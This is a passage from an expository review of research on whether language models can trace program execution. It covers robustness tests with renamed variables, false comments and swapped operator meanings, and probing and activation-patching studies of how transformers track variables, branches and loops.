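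Renaming is less prone to this problem, because nearly every program has a variable to rename. Eight of the nine models scored higher after renaming, probably because the researchers made up to two renamed versions of each program, which gave a model an extra chance. The ninth, Gemini 3, fell from 100% to 68.1% for no obvious reason. Spiess and colleagues found that renaming had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

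Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the models' explanations for LiveCodeBench. Flawed reasoning accompanied 55% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2 3B and 50% of those from Mistral 7B, compared with 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The experts may have been too lenient. In one published example, a program counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, and Llama first answered 8. After being told that this was wrong, it listed two numbers in the first range and four in the second, then gave the correct total of 7. The paper presents this as sound reasoning, although the numbers Llama listed add up to a total of 6.

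### False comments and useless code

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same two benchmarks but added material that doesn't change the value a function returns, which is what the model has to predict. Some of the changes insert useless code, such as branches that can never run and functions that nothing calls. Others insert false English statements as comments or printed messages. The most direct change is a comment with a plausible but wrong hint about the result. *TREAT* (2025), a wider evaluation that reuses these changes, describes such hints as a way to expose rationalization.

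The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for 17 models that answered at once.

| Change to the program | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout form | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Names replaced with generic ones | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Useless code added | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All three together | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| False comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| False printed messages | −12.3 | −15.0 |
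| Comments with wrong hints | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Roundabout conditions did little harm, further evidence that mirrored comparisons aren't a serious obstacle. Renaming mattered more on LiveCodeBench, where function names often describe what the function does, than on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`. Useless code lengthens a program without adding steps to its run. The losses it caused suggest that longer text could account for a few points of a real unrolling effect, but far fewer than 60.

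The results with false comments show that the models use the English in a program as well as the code. Comments in ordinary programs are usually true, so they are useful evidence when a model can't work out the answer in one go. Wrong hints reduced the number of correct answers by about 6% when the models reasoned step by step, compared with 20% when they answered at once. Step-by-step reasoning helped less with false printed messages, which still reduced correct answers by 20%, down from 24%, partly because the models copied the messages into their reasoning.

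To check whether the models hadn't realised they should ignore comments, Lam and colleagues told three of them to do so. The instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 mainly when it reasoned step by step. Without such reasoning, false comments in the LiveCodeBench programs had lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. When the model reasoned step by step, false comments lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction brought it back up to 82.1%.

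Most of the changes had little effect on *reasoning models*, which are trained to think at length before they answer. Combining all the changes to the code lowered their scores by less than two points. On LiveCodeBench, wrong hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by only 0.6 points and QwQ 32B's by 1.0, but o3-mini lost 19.6 points with little reasoning and 28.4 with a lot, so more reasoning made it more vulnerable.

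In 4 of 479 cases, a hint sent QwQ into a loop of more than 32,000 tokens. In the one case that Lam and colleagues examined in detail, QwQ worked out the correct output, but the hint led it to recheck that output repeatedly, and it finally wrote "Hmm" thousands of times. A model can therefore follow a program correctly and still fail to give the right answer.

### One rule, two meanings of plus

Changing the language's rules requires a precise way to state them. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a small language similar to C and described it with *small-step semantics*, in which each rule covers one tiny step of a run. Rule 9 of the 78 rules handles addition:

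if v3 = v1 + v2, then ⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩ → v3

The angle brackets hold an expression from the program, the current values of the variables (σ) and the loops in progress (χ). The arrow means the expression turns into v3. The plus sign inside the brackets is a symbol in the program, while the one before "then" is ordinary addition. If we replace only the ordinary addition with subtraction, the program's `+` means "subtract".

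Take the two-line program `x = 5; y = x + 2;`, with both variables already declared.

| Step | Normal rules | Plus and minus swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Store 5 in x | x = 5 | x = 5 |
| Look up x in the second line | `y = 5 + 2` | `y = 5 + 2` |
| Apply the rule for `+` | `y = 7` | `y = 3` |
| Store the result in y | y = 7 | y = 3 |

The full swap also exchanges `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". A separate condition replaces the operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models will rarely have seen in training. Each letter does the same thing as the symbol or keyword it replaces, so the model has to look up its meaning but has no old meaning to suppress.

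The benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, has three tasks. In *final state*, the model must give the final values of all variables. In *rule selection*, it must list, in order, the rules needed to execute a single statement, chosen so that no variable changes before the last step. In *full trace*, it must write out every rule and every intermediate state of a whole run. All three are scored by exact match.

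### Results by model

The next table shows the percentage of final states that models predicted correctly on short human-written programs, with the rules in small-step notation. "No rules" means the prompt contained only the program.

| Model | No rules | Normal rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, answering at once | 50 | 33 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 81 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
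| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

In their summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy of up to 90% under normal rules, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 points under altered rules and on more complex programs. Individual results varied more widely. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's accuracy fell by 92 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely fell.

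The last five models in the table are reasoning models. Having the normal rules in the prompt mostly helped them but usually lowered the other models' accuracy. Reasoning step by step roughly doubled Qwen2.5 32B's score under normal rules but didn't help with swapped symbols. Training to reason wasn't enough on its own either, since DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and QwQ did almost as badly on the swap as models without that training. Only o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most of the swapped programs. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

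Thimmaiah and colleagues also used two harder sets of programs. One contains competition programs that a language model translated into the small language. The other comes from a *fuzzer*, which here means a tool that generates programs at random.

| Program set | Programs | Median lines | Median steps in a run | Gemini 2.5 Pro: normal, swapped, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 162 | 19 | 20 | 99, 98, 100 |
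| Translated by a model | 165 | 106 | 180 | 94, 87, 93 |
| Generated by a fuzzer | 165 | 794 | 190 | 69, 39, 47 |

Even Gemini lost 30 points on the generated programs when the symbols swapped meanings. These programs' runs are hardly longer than those of the translated programs, but their code is more than seven times as long and far more complex.

The researchers also looked at which features of a program predicted failure. For programs written by people, the best predictor was usually how deeply the run went into nested loops. Going from a typical low depth to a typical high one cut the odds of a correct answer by 14% to 40%, depending on the model and notation. Nested branches usually mattered less. For the generated programs, the best predictor was usually the number of assignments in the run.

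Results on the two finer-grained tasks followed a different pattern. The table shows the four models that got any full traces right, again on human-written programs and in small-step notation or its coarser alternative.

| Model | Rule selection: normal, swapped, new symbols | Full trace: normal, swapped, new symbols |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 49, 44, 41 | 0, 0, 0 |
| o3-mini | 80, 72, 67 | 5, 3, 2 |
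| GPT-5-mini | 80, 81, 81 | 17, 15, 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94, 96, 98 | 32, 35, 35 |

All the scores in this table are for small-step notation. QwQ got traces right only in the coarser notation, and at most 18% of them.

Swapping the symbols lowered QwQ's accuracy by 91 points on final states but by only 5 points on rule selection. The model could apparently still find the rule for a symbol about as well as before, but made its errors in applying the changed rule. o3-mini didn't fit this pattern, as it lost 28 points on rule selection in the coarser notation.

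The best score for full traces was 35%, but this is weak evidence about altered rules, because Gemini did no better under the normal ones. The score reflects the strictness of the task more, since independent errors on 5% of steps would produce such a score on 20-step traces. Gemini also got 99% of final states right under normal rules, so a model can reach the correct result without being able to write down every formal step.

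### Judging whether a program is valid

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, from September 2026, uses a task that doesn't require long answers. The model receives the language's rules and a program, and must decide whether the program is valid and, if not, name the rule that describes the error. The researchers took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. The errors are `break` outside a loop, `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, modulo by zero, and an undeclared variable. Random guessing gets about 17% right.

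| Model, programs written by people | Normal rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, answering at once | 87% | 78% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, answering at once | 92% | 71% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |

The scores are much higher than for final states, so part of the earlier difficulty came from working through a whole run. But altering the rules still lowered scores. Across all the models and both notations, the median drop on programs written by people was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with new ones. On the fuzzer's programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B dropped from 90% to 57% in both conditions.

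New symbols did more harm than swapped ones here, the opposite of the result for final states. The choice of errors can explain this. Two of the five depend on recognising `break` and `continue`, which the new symbols replace but the swap leaves unchanged. Of the planted errors, only division by zero involves a swapped operator. The researchers rewrote the programs to match the altered rules, so `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless if `*` is read as multiplication.

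A model that ignored the swap could therefore still get about five out of six programs right, or 83%. The models in the table scored between 71% and 78%, so these results are little evidence that they used the swapped meanings. The test also requires the exact rule number. On one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder by zero but named Rule 24 instead of Rule 23, and the answer counted as wrong.

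### Habit, instructions and prompt length

Thimmaiah and colleagues titled their paper *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, where "priors" are expectations from training. Their data support the first half of the title better than the second. QwQ got 93% of final states right with no rules in the prompt, so ignorance of the symbols' usual meanings can't explain its 7% score when the symbols were swapped. It may have accurately applied the usual rules to a question that called for different ones.

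Before the main tests, the researchers checked that models could match a formal rule to its English description from five options. Most models were nearly perfect, including on the swapped rules, so they could read a single rule when asked about it. Prompt length can't explain the effect of the swap, because programs with swapped symbols contain as many tokens as the originals. But prompt length may explain why models that don't reason did worse when the prompt included the normal rules. The results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation typically below 2 points and never above 5.2.

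The most useful comparison is with new symbols. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 77% of the programs in the ancient script right, compared with 3% under the swap, even though each letter of the script takes up several tokens, which makes the programs longer as well as unfamiliar. The model could follow rules from the prompt reasonably well when they didn't conflict with what it had learned in training. The September study used new symbols that take one token each, so its drops in accuracy can't be due to longer programs.

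Interference from habit is therefore a good but probably incomplete explanation for the collapse under swapped symbols. QwQ got 7% of the swapped programs right with small-step rules and 71% with the coarser notation, which handles an addition in fewer rules. The habit was the same in both cases, so the way the prompt presented the rules must have mattered a lot.

QwQ may often have failed to notice the change. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the rules provided, but no warning that some symbols have new meanings, which appear only in a long list of formulas. Telling the model that `+` now means subtraction would show how much of the failure comes from not noticing. Neither study reports a comparison with programmers given the same prompts, which would be useful because people also make mistakes when a familiar symbol changes meaning.

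Success under altered rules is easier to interpret than failure. A model that relied on the usual meanings could not have reached Gemini's 98%. But a model could succeed fairly simply by translating every swapped symbol back to its normal one and then running the program as usual. If the researchers also rewrote the programs in PLSemanticsBench to match the swapped rules, as they did in the September study, translation would recover the original program, which may well be familiar.

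The paper describes the program text as unchanged, but its prompt template suggests that the text changes. The template contains a solved example that combines 10 and 23 to get 33, with a blank for the addition symbol, which would be a minus sign under the swap.

A model that translates redefined symbols into ordinary ones still has to take each symbol's meaning from the prompt and then execute the program correctly, but it doesn't have to follow a rule with no ordinary counterpart. A harder test would change how a loop works, for instance by making `while` run its body twice for each check of the condition. Renaming symbols wouldn't restore the ordinary rule, so the model would have to follow the new control flow.

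## What probes and interventions find inside models

A model that passes every rewriting test may still reach its answers in an unexpected way, so some researchers have also examined models' activations.

### Reading a value and changing it

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many programs and record the activations at one token and one layer, along with the true value of a quantity such as j. If the probe then predicts j correctly on new programs, the activations contain information about j.

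A probe that reads j accurately doesn't prove that the model stores j itself. In the first worked program, j always equals 8584 plus 920 for each completed pass. If the model kept only a count of passes, a probe could still read j perfectly by learning to multiply the count by 920 and add 8584. A powerful enough probe could even learn to execute the program from activations that contained only a copy of its text. Researchers therefore often prefer *linear* probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations. But if a linear probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the value is missing, because the model may store it in a more complicated form.

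Interventions test whether a model uses the information that probes find. In the most common kind, *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two programs that differ in one detail, such as `x = 3` and `x = 7`. They copy the activations at one token and one layer from the second run into the first, then let the remaining layers run. If the output changes from 3 to 7, those activations affect the answer. However, researchers copy all the information in those activations at once, so they can't tell from the changed output alone which part mattered.

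Probes can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CodeLlama-13B. The prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, report changes such as the removal of a jar from Box 2, and ask what one box now contains. Probes could detect the removal from the activations at the object's name ("jar") and, more accurately, from those at the box number. Erasing this information at the object's name made the model list the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not.

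### A robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, asked whether a model would form a record of program states that never appear in its training text. They used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The robot can turn left or right, put down or pick up a marker, and move forward one square if no obstacle blocks it. Their version has no branches or loops, so every instruction runs exactly once.

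Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five grids of 8 by 8 squares, the same five grids after a program had run, and then the program, which had 6 to 10 instructions. A transformer with 350 million weights learned to predict the next token of this text. In the test, it received new before-and-after grids and had to write a program that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid. This task is the reverse of predicting a program's output, but keeping track of the robot would help with both.

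For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every question with nine `pickMarker` instructions. Its programs then became more varied, but only 25% were correct three-quarters of the way through training. In the last quarter, accuracy rose to 92.4%.

Jin and Rinard ran each unfinished program on the input grids as the model wrote it. They trained probes on the model's activations to predict the robot's position relative to its start, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. The table shows the combined accuracy (the geometric mean of the three accuracies) at the end of training. Two of the probes were small neural networks.

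| Probe | Current state | One instruction ahead | Two instructions ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Guess that the exact current state won't change | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the share of correct programs. Jin and Rinard also conclude that the model encodes what it is about to write, because the two-layer probe beat the guess in the last row by 1.7 points at two instructions ahead. This is modest evidence of planning, since the margin is small and the finished grids in the prompt already show where the robot should end up.

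Jin and Rinard trained the probe on the correct intermediate states, so it might have learned to execute the programs itself, using activations that held only the input grids and a list of instructions. To test this, they gave the instructions new meanings.

| Instruction | Original meaning | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
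| `putMarker` | Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |
| `turnRight` | Turn right | Turn left | Move forward |
| `turnLeft` | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| `move` | Move forward | Move forward | Turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north on open ground and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original meanings, it ends one square east, facing east. Under the flipped meanings, it ends one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it ends one square north, facing west.

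Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, reran the model's programs, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. A probe that only interprets a list of instructions should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones.

| Probe for the current state | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
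| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, which is evidence that the model had done some of the interpreting. But the two-layer probe still reached 76.1% with meanings the model had never encountered, so the probe must have done much of the interpreting itself. The adversarial task is also harder in itself, because all five of its instructions turn or move the robot. In the original task, a probe can ignore the two instructions that involve markers, since markers don't affect any of the three facts.

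The flipped meanings give a fairer comparison, and with them the drop was only 1.7 to 5.9 points. We would expect a small drop even if the model tracks the robot, because a probe can easily mirror the original path. The finished grids also complicate this test because they match only the original meanings, so even a plain copy of the prompt would give the original probe an extra clue.

Jin and Rinard's control, which they call an intervention, changes the meanings used to train the probe, not the model's activations, so it doesn't test whether the model uses its record of the robot to choose the next instruction. Their result still bears on Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could pick up meaning from unit tests only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Ordinary next-token training on inputs, outputs and programs was apparently enough for Jin and Rinard's model to learn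 part of what the instructions do.

### Looking up a variable

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière used interventions to follow a value through a network. Their programs have 17 lines. The first 16 are assignments such as `b = 8` or `q = b`, and the last names the variable whose value the network must predict. Finding that value takes one to four steps through the assignments, and other chains of assignments lead to wrong digits. The programs have no branches, loops or arithmetic, so the task covers only how a network stores and finds values.

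The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights from scratch on 450,000 of these programs. For the first 800 training steps, its accuracy was about 12%, because it had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. During this phase, it often gave the digit on line 2 if there was one, and otherwise the digit on line 1.

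This trick works because of how the researchers generated the programs. Line 1 always assigns a digit, since there is no earlier variable to refer to. The generator is also more likely to extend long chains, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. The digits at the start of long chains therefore tend to be near the top of the program. After another long period of gradual improvement, the network learned a general method and got more than 99.9% of test programs right.

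One example program contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and ends with `#z:`, which prompts the model for the value of z. The researchers made a second version in which b starts with a different digit. They then copied activations from the second run into the first, one token and one layer at a time. If the model's answer changed to the new digit, that token was carrying the value at that layer. The table shows the path of the 8 and the layers where attention contributes most to moving it.

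| Token that carries the value | Line | Layers that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| `8` | `b = 8` | None, since the digit is already there |
| `b` | `q = b` | 6 and 7 |
| `q` | `z = q` | 7 to 9 |
| `z` | `#z:` | 7 to 9 |
| `:` | `#z:` | 11 |

The network gives its answer at the colon. One attention head in layer 8 helps with two different steps of the chain, so the network seems to reuse part of its procedure instead of having a separate procedure for each distance.

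A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activations on the line `z = q` can't depend on a question that comes later. It must work out the value of z before the question shows whether that value is needed. An interpreter does this too, whereas a person given the question first might start at z and search backwards. But Wu and colleagues conclude from their probes that the network tracks only the information it needs for lookups, not a complete program state.

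They also located the information within each token's activations. They compressed the 512 numbers at a token into 256 components, then used probes to pick out 10 that encode the digit and 26 that encode the variable's name. To confirm that the network uses this information, they swapped components between two programs. Swapping only the digit components had the expected effect on the answer in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87%.

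The line-1 trick persisted throughout training. When the answer is on line 1, the network often copies the digit to the final colon in one of the earliest layers, without passing it along the chain. Interventions at the colon in layer 2 changed the answer for more than 80% of such programs throughout training. The general method works in later layers and overrides the early answer when it is wrong. The trick probably survived because it gave the right answer on these programs and the later layers corrected its mistakes on others. The less reliable line-2 trick mattered only in the early phase. A network can therefore reach high accuracy while using different methods on different programs.

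### Testing a condition

The lookup programs always run from top to bottom. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied a simple branch, written in English rather than code. The model must output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and the prompt gives eight solved examples after this rule. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3 and one of Qwen3, all open language models.

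A true condition normally goes with the word "dog", so copying activations between prompts wouldn't show which of the two the activations carry. The researchers separated them by also writing prompts with the rule reversed, so that numbers above 5 give "cat". They then copied activations at the last token into a prompt whose correct answer was "dog". The table shows the usual answer from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, after the copy.

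| Activations copied from | If they carry the condition | If they carry the word | Copied at layer 22 | Copied at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed rule, number above 5, answer "cat" | Dog | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Reversed rule, number of 5 or less, answer "dog" | Cat | Dog | Cat | Dog |

In interventions at layer 22, the answer follows the condition, but at layer 23 it follows the word. Other interventions suggest that the model makes the comparison at the number, around layers 14 and 15, and later moves the result to the last token. The researchers found a separate record of the condition in 17 of 18 model-language combinations.

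They also looked for a reusable part that turns a true or false condition into a choice between two answers. The best candidate swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl", so these models may choose in a way that depends on the particular words. The hand-built SUBLEQ transformer does have a reusable part, since it uses the same arithmetic to select the next address in any program. The rule in this experiment only chooses which word to output, so the experiment can't show how a model continues executing code after a branch.

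### Loops and their unrolled twins

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested 16 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights on real Python code. They used 4,050 programs of each kind: loops, unrolled loops, conditionals, function calls, arithmetic and *value tracking*, in which a value passes unchanged through functions or containers. Every answer is a single digit, and loops run two to four times. In one example, a loop starts with a = 3 and b = 4, runs the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times and returns a. The unrolled version contains four copies of that line instead. Each time, a takes the old value of b, and b becomes the old value of a plus 1. The values go from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so both versions return 5.

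The study took two measurements at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer. The answer is *available* at a layer if a linear probe can read it from the activations there. The second measurement tests whether the model itself can use those activations. It copies them into a new prompt that contains the question but not the code, then runs the remaining layers. The question alone makes some digits more likely, especially 1, so the study subtracted this bias. The answer is *ready* at the first layer where the probe reads it correctly and the later layers also produce it.

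In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model studied most closely, the answer became ready an average of 10.7 layers after it became available, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across all the models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth. The gap can't be negative, because by definition an answer can't be ready before it is available. The more informative result is that the probe succeeded no later than the other test in 74.2% of cases.

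Some of the probes' early correct answers may also be guesses. Their average accuracy over the first 15% of layers already ranged from 20% to 72%, depending on the model and task. The average gap stayed at about ten layers when an answer had to be correct on three layers in a row, so luck on a single layer isn't the main explanation. But a probe could still make a good guess from the digits in a program before the model had computed anything.

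Chen and colleagues sort the runs into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Did the answer become ready? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | The model gave the right answer |
| Overprocessed | Yes | Later layers changed it, and the model gave a wrong answer |
| Misresolved | No | The last quarter of the layers settled on a wrong digit |
| Unresolved | No | The last quarter of the layers didn't settle on any digit |

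The four groups exclude a few runs in which the answer never became available. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was still right in 17.7% of the runs where the answer never became ready. The next table shows how often each outcome occurred in that model.

| Kind of program | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Conditional | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
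| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Unrolled loop | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| Function call | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |

Results were much better for conditionals than for loops, but the two kinds of program also differ in whether the answer appears in the code. One published conditional returns 7 if a number is at least 42 and 3 otherwise, so both possible answers are in the text. A loop's answer usually has to be calculated, as in the arithmetic programs, which had the worst results. The 2014 network also did better at choosing a number than at computing one.

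The way the model failed depended on what made the program harder. When arithmetic programs grew from two steps to four, the share of resolved runs fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and overprocessed runs rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. The answer still became available at about the same depth in the model, but the model more often lost it. When function calls went from one level deep to three, resolved runs fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, and unresolved runs rose from 19.1% to 57.4%, with most of those answers never becoming usable.

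Comparing loops with their unrolled versions is fair because each pair performs the same computation. Unrolling reduced the share of resolved runs by 7.5 percentage points, far less than the losses of up to 70 points that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported for partial unrolling. The answer became available at a similar depth in both versions, but afterwards it more often became ready in the loop version and more often stayed unresolved in the unrolled one.

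To find out what the later layers did differently, the researchers examined 107 pairs where each step changes two variables, as in the example. The loop and unrolled versions looked alike up to layer 21 of 28, and then the model increasingly favoured the right digit in the loop version. Most of this advantage came from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. In 70 pairs where the model got the unrolled version wrong, the researchers replaced some of the layer outputs for that version with those from another run.

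| Outputs copied into the unrolled run | Average share of the gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs in layers 25 and 26, from the matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP in layer 26, from the matching loop | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| MLP in layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |
| Attention in layer 26, from the matching loop | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |

The gap is the difference in how strongly the two versions favoured the right digit. The control with an unrelated program replaced only one layer, so the fair comparison is with the second row rather than the first. In that row, the matching loop closed twice as much of the gap as the control did but corrected only one answer. The matching loop also has the same answer as the unrolled program, so its late MLP outputs may simply contain that answer. The test therefore identifies where the model strengthens an answer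 but gives little evidence of how the model worked through the four steps.

Three further interventions tested whether the stages match their names. In the first, the researchers copied activations into a neutral prompt and let the model write any token. Activations from before the readiness layer gave the right digit in 3% to 18% of cases, depending on the task and layer, and those from the readiness layer did so in 20% to 44%. An increase is unsurprising because this test closely resembles the one that defines readiness. The increase was smallest for loops, from about 10% to 20%.

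For overprocessed runs, one intervention mixed the activations from the readiness layer back in two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of the wrong answers on average, which supports the idea that the model had a usable answer and lost it. On loops, however, the intervention corrected 46% of the wrong answers but made 32% of the right answers wrong.

For unresolved runs, activations from the layer where the answer first became available were mixed in near the end of the model. This corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers and left 84% to 100% of the right ones intact. Some of the correct answers were apparently already present in a form the model could have used, but most of the runs stayed wrong.

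When a probe finds the right answer in a failed run, the model's output scores may reveal it too, so it isn't necessarily hidden knowledge. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes six models that tracked a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values in the program would. But the right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe did not do better than the model's output scores in any of the six models.

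### Looking for updates on every pass

Together, the studies of the robot, the variables and the loops are strong evidence that transformers can do more than match surface patterns. They can form internal records that are not in their training text, and in the lookup network those records determine the answer. But none of the three studies shows a model updating a variable on each pass through a loop. The robot and lookup programs have no loops, and Chen and colleagues probed only for the final answer, after the model had read the whole program.

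An unrolled program gives each step its own line, where a network could store the new value. The body of a loop appears only once, so a model that answers immediately would probably have to update the value from layer to layer. If it did, a probe for j in the first worked program would decode 9504 from an early layer, 10424 from a later one, and so on. If researchers raised one of these values by 100 inside the model, the final answer should also rise by 100.

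Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for such a trail when models track rearranged items. They trained language models to give the current order of three or five items after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, probes should be able to read the order at one more position in the sequence with each layer. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as described earlier, the number of readable positions should double with each layer.

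The probing and patching results both fitted doubling. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Knowing this rules out half of the possible orders, and the models then found the right one by combining rearrangements. Models that used the shortcut usually did worse on long lists. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model. They caution that their tests can rule out methods but can't fully establish which one a model uses.

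Language models not trained on such a task may not combine the steps at all. Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B's activations at the end of the box descriptions. They could tell whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. The box's earlier contents didn't show up in earlier layers either. The model seems to collect the relevant facts all at once when it reaches the question, which is quite unlike how the small lookup network works.

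The model marks a removed object as gone from every box, so the researchers expected it to fail when the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark brought the object back in roughly 60% to 66% of these failures. When an object was removed and then put into another box, the smaller model still left it out 62% of the time, but the larger one did so only 1% of the time. An interpreter would get all of these cases right because it applies each change to the current state.

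The network that comes closest to updating on every pass contains a loop itself. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a shuffled list of links that join 16 points in a circle and asked which point lies a given number of links from the start. In Python, this would be a for-loop around `s = next[s]`, but the networks saw only the links and the question. One network applied the same four layers eight times, while another had 32 different layers and eight times as many weights.

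In the network that repeated its layers, probes found the intermediate points one after another over successive repetitions. On a question with four links, for example, the final point was readable by layer 16. Patching confirmed that the network used these intermediate results. The pace depended on how many repetitions the network had, so one repetition didn't always correspond to one link. The 32-layer network could also solve the task, but only with a lower learning rate or extra feedback on its middle layers. With the lower rate, it reached the same answers without this gradual progression. Nothing beyond the starting point was readable for the first 25 layers, and then all the points appeared within about five layers.

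According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), networks can learn to track state from code if the training code prints its intermediate values and the network's design suits keeping a running state. Ordinary code rarely prints that much. Its branches may also depend on random numbers or outside data that the model can't see. In that case, even a perfect tracker could only keep a list of possible states and their probabilities.
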